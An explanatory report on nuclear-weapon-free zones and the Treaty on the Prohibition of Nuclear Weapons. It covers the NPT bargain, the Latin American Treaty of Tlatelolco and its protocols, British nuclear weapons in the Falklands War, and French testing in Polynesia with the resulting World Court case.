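# Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

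## What are nuclear-weapon-free zones and the prohibition treaty?

A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a region whose states have agreed by treaty to keep nuclear weapons out entirely, under a system of verification. Five such zones exist, in Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a majority of the world's states adopted in 2017, extends the ban to every state that joins, regardless of region. States without nuclear weapons wrote all six treaties, and it remains an open question whether rules made without the leading powers can constrain them.

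### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

All six treaties operate alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which nearly every country has joined. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the category to five countries: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Under Article I, these five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire the weapons. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from every member, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.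 Article VII, which the United Nations' *Overview of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones* quotes, protects "the right of any group of States to conclude regional treaties" that keep nuclear weapons off their territory altogether.

Many of the states that gave up the weapons find this exchange lopsided. Their own duty took effect when they joined and inspectors check it, while the five nuclear powers have a duty to negotiate with no deadline and no inspections. Algeria made this complaint in a UN debate documented by the Acronym Institute. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit themselves to talks on elimination, and a special committee to set a timetable for reductions. At the 2000 NPT review conference, the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and a later UN resolution, reproduced in the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Appendix III*, repeats those words. More than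 12,000 warheads remain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, according to the UN News report carried in allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). The states without weapons also gave up some leverage in 1995, when the members extended the NPT indefinitely.

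The bargain still benefits the non-nuclear states, because each gains from its neighbours' promise not to arm, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do about Article VI. That is probably a large part of why only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

The NPT recognises five countries as "nuclear-weapon states". North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel also have nuclear weapons, and the last three never joined the treaty. In this report, "nuclear-armed states" means all nine. Under the zone treaties, promises are sought only from the five nuclear-weapon states. In the United Nations' *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025), a compilation of views from governments and other bodies, India calls itself "a nuclear-weapon State", gives a general assurance that it respects the existing zones, and asks for a framework that includes every country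 with nuclear weapons.

Umbrella states have no nuclear weapons and rely on a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them. Most NATO members are in this position, as are Japan, South Korea and Australia. All of them stayed outside the prohibition treaty, along with the nine nuclear-armed states, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) noted. Joining a zone does not commit a government to rejecting nuclear deterrence. Australia, for example, belongs to the South Pacific zone but still relies on the American deterrent. CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, treats such alliances as a potential limitation of zones.

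### What counts as a zone

The General Assembly fixed the definition on 11 December 1975 in resolution 3472 B, listed as the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones* (1975). The vote was 82 to 10, with 36 abstentions. To qualify under the resolution:

- A group of states must create the zone by treaty, in the free exercise of their sovereignty.
- The treaty must define a "statute of total absence of nuclear weapons", including a procedure for drawing the zone's boundaries.
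- It must set up an international system of verification and control.
- The General Assembly must recognise the result as a zone.

"Total absence" is the demanding requirement. The Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum* points out that the states in zones are all NPT members and so may not acquire nuclear weapons in any case. But NATO reads the NPT as letting a country host an ally's nuclear bombs as long as the ally keeps control of them, and several NATO members do so. A zone treaty prohibits such hosting.

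In 1999 the UN Disarmament Commission, a body open to all UN members, added a set of guidelines by consensus. Its *Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1999) bases zones on "arrangements freely arrived at among the States of the region concerned". The initiative should come only from within the region, and all of the region's states should take part. They should consult the nuclear-weapon states during drafting to make the result easier for them to accept, but the guidelines give those states no veto. Members should renounce developing, making, possessing, testing and transporting any nuclear explosive device, refuse to let anyone else station one in the zone, and put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. Each member may decide for itself whether to allow visits by foreign ships and aircraft.

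The guidelines are recommendations drawn from existing practice, which the Commission described as a non-exhaustive list, but they still influence debate. The condition that all states of a region take part is especially hard to meet. For example, a UN conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction had held five annual sessions by May 2025, and Israel had attended none of them. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly resolution *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2024) ordered the first full study of zones since the 1970s and treated the guidelines as a starting point. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a group of experts from fifteen states for the study, including China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

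Several arrangements resemble zones without meeting the definition. In 1999, for example, Austria adopted a constitutional law that forbids making, storing, transporting, testing or using nuclear weapons in the country, or building facilities to station them. Austria told the United Nations that it has in effect met the key legal requirements of a zone since then, but chose not to seek international recognition. That claim is fair for conduct inside Austria, but the law is unilateral. No treaty partners can hold Austria to it, and no nuclear power has made a promise alongside it.

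Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, declared itself free of nuclear weapons in 1992, and the General Assembly welcomed the declaration in 1998. The five nuclear-weapon states then issued a joint statement confirming that the security assurances they had given in 1995 to NPT members without nuclear weapons also applied to Mongolia. The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones (1975-2000)* (2024) describes this statement as crucial to the country's recognition. Mongolia thus obtained a political promise from all five states without a regional treaty. Because one country is not a group of states, the UN refers to Mongolia's "nuclear-weapon-free status" and counts only five zones. CIMSEC counts nine by adding Mongolia, outer space, the Moon and the seabed.

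The treaties on uninhabited places differ from those on inhabited regions in who made the rules. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 keeps them off the ocean floor. No state governs these areas, as the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Weapons-Free Zones in Asia* observes, so no local population could take the initiative. The United States and the Soviet Union helped write all three treaties, limiting themselves in places where they had little wish to put weapons.

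### How outside powers join, and on what terms

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs the treaty to announce that it intends to join, and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its legislature, to accept it as binding. The Marshall Islands signed the South Pacific treaty on 3 March 2025, intending to ratify it later, according to the Pacific news service PINA. A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it, and each treaty sets its own threshold for this.

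Treaties bind only the states that accept them, and a zone treaty alone does not bind the United States or China, so drafters attach protocols, separate agreements that outside states can sign and ratify. Under some protocols, states with overseas territories in the region agree to apply the zone's rules there, and under others the nuclear powers agree not to test in the zone. The most sought-after protocols contain a negative security assurance, a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. Nuclear powers also make such promises in national statements, but a ratified protocol makes them legally binding.

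Even then, a state may attach conditions. A reservation excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for the state that makes it. An interpretative declaration is meant only to explain how the state reads the text. For example, a nuclear power might promise never to use nuclear weapons against a zone's members, but declare that it reads the promise as lapsing if a member joins another nuclear power in attacking it. Although the state calls this an interpretation, it has kept an exception that the text does not mention.

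The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which covers Latin America, opened for signature in February 1967. In its Additional Protocol II, nuclear-weapon states promise not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. The United States signed the protocol in April 1968 and ratified it in May 1971, which made the promise binding on it, subject to the declarations it had attached. Argentina now urges the nuclear-weapon states to withdraw their declarations because it considers some of them to be reservations, which the treaty prohibits.

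The table lists the five zone treaties and, for each one, the position of the five nuclear-weapon states on the protocol that contains the promise not to use nuclear weapons.

| Treaty (region) | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Parties | Signed the non-use protocol | Ratified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (Latin America and the Caribbean) | 14 February 1967 | 1969, state by state | 33 | All five | All five |
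| Rarotonga (South Pacific) | 6 August 1985 | 11 December 1986 | 13 | All five | China, France, Russia, UK |
| Bangkok (Southeast Asia) | 15 December 1995 | March 1997 | 10 | None | None |
| Pelindaba (Africa) | 11 April 1996 | 15 July 2009 | More than 40 | All five | China, France, Russia, UK |
| Central Asia | 8 September 2006 | 2009 | 5 | All five | China, France, Russia, UK |

The regional treaties took effect at very different speeds. Tlatelolco took effect for each state individually, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026), so no state could delay the others. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, reports that Rarotonga received the eight ratifications it needed in just over sixteen months. The ten Southeast Asian states listed by the International Peace Institute (2010) brought their treaty into force about as fast, but the African treaty took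 thirteen years. Asagiri notes in *Central Asia Marks 20 Years of Its Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* (2026) that the Central Asian zone is the only one wholly in the northern hemisphere and that it borders both Russia and China.

The entries for the nuclear powers follow the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*, which is current to 1 December 2020. Later statements are consistent with it. In May 2025 China told the UN that Tlatelolco's Additional Protocol II was still the only protocol all five nuclear powers had ratified, and France said it hoped to keep talking with the Southeast Asian states about signing their protocol. A year later the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said zone members were still calling for faster ratification and for talks on the reservations (Nakamitsu (2026), in *Opening Remarks at Side Event*).

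No nuclear-weapon state had signed the Southeast Asian protocol. The United States had signed the South Pacific, African and Central Asian protocols but had not ratified any of them, although President Barack Obama sent the first two to the Senate in 2011 and the third in 2015. Pacific leaders used the fortieth anniversary of their treaty to urge the United States to ratify.

### A ban for the whole world

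The prohibition treaty outlaws nuclear weapons altogether, rather than drawing a boundary and asking the nuclear powers to respect it. A UN conference adopted the text on 7 July 2017, according to the United Nations treaty record, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), an annual survey of support for the treaty. Its members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or assist anyone else in doing so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. At the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries. The parties closed their first review conference on 4 December 2026 with a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as Jiji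 Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

The nuclear powers' responses to these rules therefore range from full ratification with conditions, in Latin America, to outright rejection of the 2017 treaty. Consent is a poor measure of how much a rule constrains a government, because a government can ratify a protocol that forbids only what it never planned to do, or reject a treaty and still find that its allies will no longer host its weapons or that testing does it more harm than good. A rule constrains a nuclear power if that power tests, deploys or threatens to use its weapons less than it would have without the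 rule, but it is hard to find out what it would have done.

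## How did Latin America create the first zone in a populated region?

Latin America offers the longest record for judging how a zone affects a nuclear power's behavior. Its governments wrote the Treaty of Tlatelolco before the NPT existed, and all five nuclear-weapon states eventually promised not to use nuclear weapons against its members. In 1982 Britain, one of the five, sent warships carrying nuclear weapons to the region to fight the Falklands War.

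### From the missile crisis to a treaty

Afonso Arinos de Melo Franco, Brazil's foreign minister, proposed the zone in 1962. That October the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers came close to war. As Brazil told the United Nations in 2025, the crisis gave the proposal momentum because governments across the region had seen that hosting a superpower's weapons could endanger a country's neighbours. Brazil and three other countries drafted a General Assembly resolution that autumn. Cuba wanted any zone to also cover Puerto Rico and the Panama Canal Zone, and the sponsors did not press for a vote.

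On 29 April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico said they were ready to sign an agreement not to make, receive, store or test nuclear weapons. The General Assembly backed the idea in November. Brazil's government lost much of its enthusiasm after the military coup of 1964, and Mexico took the lead. Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat, chaired the commission that drafted the text in Mexico City. Outside powers could observe and comment, but the region's governments decided the wording. They opened the treaty for signature on 14 February 1967, more than sixteen months before the NPT. García Robles shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982, largely for this work.

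### What the members gave up

Article 1 contains the treaty's main obligations, and it is unchanged in the amended text in *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), from OPANAL, the regional agency that the treaty set up. Members may use nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes. On their own territory, including their territorial sea and airspace, they must prevent anyone from testing, using, making, acquiring, receiving, storing, installing or deploying nuclear weapons. This applies whoever owns the weapons, so a repeat of the Soviet deployment in Cuba would break the treaty. Members also promise not to take part in, encourage or authorise the testing, use, manufacture or possession of nuclear weapons anywhere. The text does not mention transit, which the drafters left to each government.

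The drafters could not agree about "peaceful" nuclear explosions. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges, and Brazil and Argentina did not want to give up a technology that the superpowers might keep for themselves. Article 18 allows members to carry out explosions for peaceful purposes, even with "devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons", so long as they respect Articles 1 and 5. But Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and has characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". A charge powerful enough to move a hillside could also destroy a city, so it seems to fit this definition and therefore to be forbidden by Article 1.

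Brazil and Argentina read Article 18 as giving members the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, while Mexico and the United States read it as a permission with no practical effect. Britain shared the second view, and declared when it ratified the protocols that no such explosion could take place until someone developed a device that could not be used as a weapon. Its declaration is printed in the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1970). The Netherlands took neither side and declared that Suriname and the Netherlands Antilles should have the same rights under the article as the members.

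The British reading fits the cross-reference to Articles 1 and 5 better, but it gives the words about "similar" devices almost no effect. The drafters probably chose wording that both sides could sign despite their disagreement. No member ever carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion. Argentina and Brazil ended the argument in 1991, when they agreed with each other to renounce such explosions because nobody could distinguish peaceful devices from weapons.

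### Who checks

Each member must open talks on a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 180 days of ratifying. Members also report to OPANAL and the IAEA every six months that nothing prohibited has happened on their territory. If a member suspects another, it can ask OPANAL's five-member Council to authorise a request for more information, and the Council can ask the IAEA for a special inspection.

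The 1967 text gave the Council its own power to inspect. In 1992 the members amended the treaty to leave special inspections to the IAEA alone. Argentina and Brazil had worried that regional inspectors would expose industrial secrets. OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a paper for the new UN study of zones, describes these amendments as the main reason that Argentina, Brazil and Chile became parties after more than 25 years outside the zone. However, Argentina and Brazil had also wound down their rivalry by then.

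OPANAL's remaining work is mostly paperwork. Since 2018 members have been able to use a standard form on which an official certifies, in one sentence, that no prohibited activity took place. OPANAL introduced the form because reports kept arriving late, which the agency attributes to the number of ministries involved. The IAEA's work is far more thorough, but its inspectors track nuclear material through civilian plants and are not well placed to notice a foreign warhead on a visiting ship. If a member breaks the treaty, OPANAL's General Conference can make recommendations and, if the breach endangers peace, report it to the UN Security Council and the Organization of American States. The treaty itself contains no penalties.

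### The waiver clause

During the drafting Mexico wanted a treaty that would start work at once. Brazil wanted one that would bind nobody until everybody, including Cuba and the nuclear powers, had come in. Article 29 (Article 28 in the 1967 numbering) gave both of them what they asked for. By default, the treaty enters into force only when four conditions are met:

- Every state in the region has ratified it.
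- Every outside state with territories in the region has ratified Additional Protocol I.
- Every nuclear power has ratified Additional Protocol II.
- The members have concluded their safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

But any state may waive some or all of these conditions for itself, in a declaration made when it ratifies the treaty or later. For a state that waives all four, the treaty takes effect the day it deposits its declaration.

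Mexico ratified in September 1967 and waived all the conditions for the treaty's entry into force. But a treaty needs at least two parties, and El Salvador became the second on 22 April 1968. The treaty entered into force that day, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*. Other accounts give 1969, when the number of states that had ratified with this waiver reached eleven and Mexico could convene the meeting that set up OPANAL.

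Brazil ratified the treaty in January 1968 but did not waive its conditions for entry into force. Until it did so in May 1994, its only duty under the treaty was the general one not to defeat its purpose. Chile also ratified without a waiver, in 1974, and Argentina signed in 1967 but did not ratify at the time.

Cuba objected to American hostility and to the American base at Guantánamo, and did not sign until 1995. It ratified in October 2002, the last of the 33 states to do so. Because the treaty let states waive its four conditions, those willing to go ahead did not have to wait for Cuba. Without the waiver, Mexico's obligations would have begun only in October 2002, 35 years after Mexico ratified.

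The clause let Brazil present itself as a supporter of the zone for a quarter of a century while keeping its nuclear options open. States that waived the conditions for entry into force gave up some leverage over the nuclear powers, since their own restraint no longer depended on what those powers did. The loss was probably small, because none of these states had a weapons programme to hold back. In exchange they got a working treaty that outside powers could join one at a time. When Britain ratified the protocols in 1969, it said it hoped to encourage other nuclear powers, and the Latin American states still outside, to follow.

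Waivers could not solve every membership problem. The original text shut out any territory in dispute between an outside power and a Latin American state, which excluded Guyana and Belize. The Dutch treaty gazette, the Tractatenblad (1971), records that Venezuela, which claims much of Guyana, ratified with a full waiver and insisted in the same document that this rule still applied to Guyana. In 1991 the members replaced the rule. The new test, according to a later issue of the Tractatenblad, was membership of the United Nations on 10 December 1985, which both countries met.

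The zone's expansion into the open ocean did have to wait for the last state. Until all four conditions were met, the zone covered only the members' own territory, waters and airspace. It would then expand to a huge area of the Atlantic and Pacific, in places thousands of kilometres from land. OPANAL dates that expansion to 2002, so it had not happened when British ships sailed to the Falklands in 1982.

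### How the outside powers joined

Additional Protocol I commits outside states responsible for territories in the region to apply the treaty's prohibitions and safeguards there. Only the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands qualify. Additional Protocol II commits the nuclear-weapon states to respect the zone and not to contribute to violations of it, in addition to the non-use promise. China and Russia have no territories in the region and cannot join Protocol I, so the summary that OPANAL sent to the United Nations in 2025 is imprecise in describing all five nuclear-weapon states as parties to both protocols.

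The dates for Protocol I come from the entry *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

| State | Protocol I signed | Protocol I ratified | Protocol II signed | Protocol II ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | December 1967 | December 1969 | December 1967 | December 1969 |
| Netherlands | March 1968 | July 1971 | Not eligible | Not eligible |
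| United States | May 1977 | November 1981 | April 1968 | May 1971 |
| France | March 1979 | August 1992 | July 1973 | March 1974 |
| China | Not eligible | Not eligible | August 1973 | June 1974 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | Not eligible | Not eligible | May 1978 | January 1979 |

Britain was the first to join both protocols. The United States accepted Protocol II fairly quickly but resisted Protocol I, which would restrict what it could do in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. President Jimmy Carter signed Protocol I in 1977, and ratification took another four years. France objected on constitutional grounds. Martinique, Guadeloupe and French Guiana are legally part of France, and the government did not want parts of the republic to have different nuclear statuses. It dropped its objection in 1992, the year it also joined the NPT.

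China's adherence is more surprising because its government dismissed the NPT in the early 1970s as a device of the superpowers. Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, argued for Protocol II when he visited Beijing in 1973, and China signed that summer. The Soviet Union held out longest. It complained that the treaty allowed peaceful explosions, did not ban transit and covered too much ocean, and it also had to consider its ally Cuba. It signed when Echeverría's successor, José López Portillo, visited Moscow.

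The region's governments thus brought in every power they wanted by persisting for 25 years. It is less clear how much those powers gave up. None of them had an evident plan to use nuclear weapons against a Latin American country, so Protocol II required little of them. Protocol I required somewhat more because it closed bases and harbours to nuclear weapons on territory that the outside states themselves controlled, and the United States and France took the longest to join it.

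### Promises with exceptions

All five nuclear-weapon states except China attached interpretative declarations to their protocols. The most contentious ones concern war. Britain declared that if a party to the treaty committed an act of aggression with the support of a nuclear-weapon state, Britain would be "free to reconsider" how far Protocol II still bound it. The Soviet declaration of 1978 made a similar exception for aggression. The American declaration instead said that an armed attack by a party with a nuclear power's help would be incompatible with that party's own duties under Article 1. France and Russia also refuse to recognise the ocean part of the zone, arguing that states cannot impose rules on the high seas.

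Article 28 of the treaty bans reservations, and Protocol II adopts the ban. OPANAL therefore argues that some of the declarations are "de facto reservations". It relies on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for treaties and defines a reservation by its purpose, whatever it is called. Protocol II contains an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons against the parties, so a state that says it may "reconsider" the promise in certain wars has added a condition.

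This argument is convincing against the British and Russian clauses on aggression. It is weaker against the American one, which is at least framed as an interpretation of Article 1. A state that helped a nuclear power wage nuclear war would violate Article 1, but the American wording covers any armed attack assisted by a nuclear power, even a purely conventional one, and it is hard to find that in the text. The case against France has a different weakness. The French paragraph that OPANAL wants replaced belongs to Protocol I, which does not adopt the treaty's ban on reservations. OPANAL can still object that the paragraph defeats the treaty's purpose, but it cannot simply cite Article 28.

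In November 2014 OPANAL's members asked their secretary-general for a plan to get the declarations revised or withdrawn. OPANAL then offered each of the four powers draft "adjustments". For France and Russia, these would replace the disputed paragraph on the ocean with a joint statement that the zone's boundary implies no claim to sovereignty or jurisdiction. Britain could keep its clause on aggression, with the adjustment as the agreed interpretation. The offers would have let each government change its position without admitting that it had made an illegal reservation.

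None of the four accepted. By June 2025 they had told OPANAL that their declarations remained valid and that they did not foresee updating or withdrawing them. OPANAL's members had repeated the request in a declaration on the treaty's fiftieth anniversary (OPANAL, 2017) and, according to NTI, at a special session in November 2022. They made it again in a communiqué on the fifty-ninth anniversary (OPANAL, 2026).

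The campaign has produced some diplomacy, but after more than eleven years every declaration that OPANAL set out to remove is still in place. A General Assembly resolution adopted without a vote in December 2016 recognised the zone's "legitimate interests" in receiving "full and unequivocal security assurances". All six parties to the protocols attended the 2017 anniversary session, according to an OPANAL memorandum to the United Nations. In October 2025, the Brazilian ambassador Sergio França Danese, speaking for OPANAL, presented its dialogue with the nuclear powers as a way to reduce nuclear risks, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 11th plenary meeting* (2025).

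### Nuclear weapons off the Falklands

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Britain sent a naval task force within days. Several of its ships carried nuclear depth bombs, which are used against submarines, as they routinely did. This is the only known case of a party to the protocols taking nuclear weapons into a war in the region.

The British government did not acknowledge at the time that the task force had carried nuclear weapons. In April the defence minister Viscount Trenchard had ruled out using them in the dispute. When a member of the House of Lords asked in July whether the task force had carried any, Trenchard replied that he had nothing to add, according to Hansard (1982). The Ministry of Defence confirmed in December 2003 that the ships had carried them. *Nuclear arms on Falkland ships*, by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ,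 reported the ministry's statement that crews had moved the weapons from ship to ship to keep them out of the Latin American zone. A digest by OODA Loop (2003) reported that seven containers were lightly damaged in the transfers and that the weapons never reached the combat zone.

A file later released to the National Archives contradicts that last point. Declassified UK reported from the file that in mid-May the aircraft carrier *Hermes* had 18 of the weapons on board, the carrier *Invincible* had 12 and the supply ship *Regent* had one, all inside the exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the islands. The count may include inert rounds, which contained no fissile material and were used for training or measuring wear. The number of live weapons is still uncertain. The Ministry of Defence (2020) could find no record of the number when it answered a freedom-of-information request,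 and the table of transfers it had already published gives dates and places for the live weapons but no quantities.

Britain's legal obligations applied to only part of the zone. Under Protocol I it could not deploy nuclear weapons on the Falklands or their dependencies, or in their territorial waters and airspace. The foreign office minister Douglas Hurd told Parliament in July 1982 that the treaty was not in force in the South Atlantic beyond those limits, because some countries had yet to ratify it (Hansard 1982). He was right, since under the treaty the ocean area could not take effect until every condition had been met. Argentina was one of the countries that had not ratified, so it was also not covered by Britain's promise under Protocol II, which extends only to the treaty's parties.

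So the treaty did not forbid Britain to use nuclear weapons against Argentina, and it does not explain why Britain did not use them. There is also no sign that the war cabinet considered using them.

The treaty did influence where the ships could go. British officials argued over the weapons for weeks. The Foreign Office wanted them taken off, but the Navy refused in case Soviet submarines intervened. A defence ministry minute listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* archive said that crews could in principle unload them during a planned stop at Ascension Island without delaying the operation. The Navy prevailed, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher insisted that no ship carrying nuclear weapons enter the three-mile territorial waters around the islands because that could breach Tlatelolco, according to the official historian Lawrence Freedman, cited by Declassified UK.

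Officials had other reasons for caution, above all the fear that Argentina would sink a ship and the loss of a nuclear weapon would become public. That fear was realistic, since another document in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive shows that crews removed an inert round from the destroyer *Sheffield* on 16 April, less than three weeks before an Argentine missile hit the ship. But the three-mile limit exactly matches the legal boundary, and fear of losing a weapon does not explain that choice, because a ship is barely safer just outside three miles than just inside. This is therefore one of the few cases where a zone's effect on a nuclear power's wartime orders is visible. It was a small concession, however, since the carriers had good military reasons to stay far out at sea.

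Nobody outside the British government could have checked whether the ships obeyed. OPANAL's reports and inspections cover the territory of the treaty's members but not the warships of a protocol state, and Britain would neither confirm nor deny where its weapons were. Members therefore could not verify Hurd's statement to Parliament that he knew of no infractions. The Buenos Aires Times reported that, after the file became public, Argentina's foreign ministry raised the possibility that Britain had broken the treaty and asked for assurance that no nuclear weapons remained in the South Atlantic, even in sunken ships.

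Argentina has been a party to the treaty since 1994, so Britain's promise not to use nuclear weapons would now protect it, unless Argentina attacked with a nuclear power's support. OPANAL considers the ocean area to have been in force since 2002, but it is still disputed whether the treaty bars nuclear-armed ships from crossing the high seas there.

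## Did the South Pacific states end French nuclear testing?

The nuclear powers had little to give up in Latin America, but France was already testing nuclear weapons in the South Pacific. It carried out 193 tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996, and the territory's neighbours tried to stop it with boycotts, lawsuits and eventually a treaty. France did stop, and it has since promised by treaty not to resume testing. But it also had its own reasons to stop, most of which had little to do with those neighbours.

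### The test programme

France began testing in the Algerian Sahara in 1960. In July 1962, the month Algeria became independent, French leaders chose two remote Polynesian atolls, Moruroa and Fangataufa, as the next test sites. French Polynesia's assembly ceded the atolls to the French state in 1964. The assembly apologised for that vote in July 2026, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Nucléaire* (2026).

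France carried out its first nuclear test in Polynesia on 2 July 1966. It exploded 46 devices in the atmosphere up to 1974 and then 147 underground, in shafts drilled beneath the atolls. These figures come from *reconnaître les victimes de l’exposition aux essais nucléaires français*, a report by the French senator François-Noël Buffet (2026) on a bill to compensate victims. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already given up atmospheric tests under a 1963 treaty that France and China refused to sign.

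The army fired some of the early tests from platforms on the lagoon, so the fireball sucked up water and coral, which fell back as radioactive debris. Buffet reports that at least five tests between 1966 and 1971 produced about ten times as much fallout as the others. The army was supposed to fire only when the wind would carry the cloud towards empty ocean, but some forecasts were wrong, and some clouds drifted over inhabited islands. People there drank rainwater from open cisterns and ate local shellfish, which concentrate radioactive material. Moving the tests underground kept most of the radioactivity in the rock, although France recorded 42 leaks of radioactive gas.

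Officials also withheld warnings. After the Centaure test in July 1974, they knew 48 hours ahead that the cloud was heading for Tahiti, the most populous island, but did not tell anyone to take shelter. They had stocked potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid, since 1966, but did not give it to civilians for fear of arousing distrust. The physicist Sébastien Philippe later estimated that about 110,000 people, most of the territory's population, could have received more than 1 millisievert of radiation in 1974. One millisievert is less than half of what an average person receives from natural sources in a year, but France later adopted it as the threshold for compensation.

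The number of people the tests made ill is much less certain. A French study published in 2023 compared 395 Polynesians who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not, and found no clear link with the tests, but it cautioned that low dose estimates and inconsistent results limited its conclusions. It estimated that the tests could account for between 0.6% and 7.7% of thyroid cancers among people who had lived through them. Overall cancer rates are lower in French Polynesia than in mainland France, but a modest number of extra cases would not show up in such totals. Since 1985, the territory's social insurance fund has counted 13,000 to 15,000 people with one of the 23 illnesses that French law links to radiation. That count shows how many people might claim compensation, but it is a poor guide to how many the tests harmed, because most of these illnesses are cancers with many causes.

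By 2017, France had compensated only 3% of 1,216 claims under its first compensation law, passed in 2010. It then loosened the rules, and by 2025 it had paid 108 million euros on 1,538 claims. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in June 2025 that the radiation threshold still unfairly excluded victims. Parliament gave final approval to a new law on 1 December 2026, after the government tried unsuccessfully to rewrite much of it, as LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) reported. The law drops the threshold and reopens rejected claims, but tightens some residence rules, according to Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026). Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) put the possible cost at 2.3 billion euros over ten to twenty years. Scientists still cannot tell which individual cancers the tests caused, so the law presumes a link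 for anyone with a listed illness who was in a specified area during a specified period.

### Boycotts and the World Court

Opposition grew in the early 1970s, when Australia and New Zealand elected Labour governments hostile to the tests. Australian unions refused to handle French ships and mail. New Zealand sent two frigates in turn to the edge of the test area in 1973, the first with a cabinet minister on board. Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France, and small protest boats sailed into waters France had closed to shipping.

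On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. Australia argued that fallout was landing on its territory, some 6,000 kilometres from Moruroa, and that further atmospheric tests would be illegal. France did not appear, but replied that the fallout was negligible and that the Court had no jurisdiction. On 22 June the Court ordered that, while the case continued, France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia. France carried out two more series of atmospheric tests, in the summers of 1973 and 1974. It also withdrew from the agreements that had given the Court a basis for hearing the case.

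On 8 June 1974, shortly before the second series, the office of France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France could move to underground tests after that summer's explosions. The French embassies sent the news directly to Canberra and Wellington. The note to New Zealand added that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", which left France room to change its mind. Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference in July that the series would be the last in the atmosphere. In October his defence minister agreed that he had left out the qualifying phrase.

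The International Court of Justice decided the case on the basis of these statements. In its judgment of 20 December, *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), it reasoned that Australia's real aim was to end atmospheric tests, and that France had now committed itself to ending them. The Court held that a government's public statement can bind it in law if it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the statement or gives anything in return. It based this on good faith, the principle that also makes treaties binding. Other states may rely on such a statement, so France was not free to reconsider it at will. The Court therefore found, by nine votes to six, that there was nothing left to decide. It reached the same result in New Zealand's case.

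This reasoning is weakest on intention. France had never said it meant to take on a legal duty, and it insisted throughout that its tests broke no rule. Australia did not think France had made a commitment either. Its attorney-general told the Senate in September that the French foreign minister's latest statement fell "far short of an undertaking". The Court itself said that judges should read a state's promises narrowly when they limit its freedom, yet it found a lasting obligation in a communiqué and some remarks to journalists. This let the judges avoid deciding whether atmospheric testing was illegal and issuing a judgment that France would probably have ignored.

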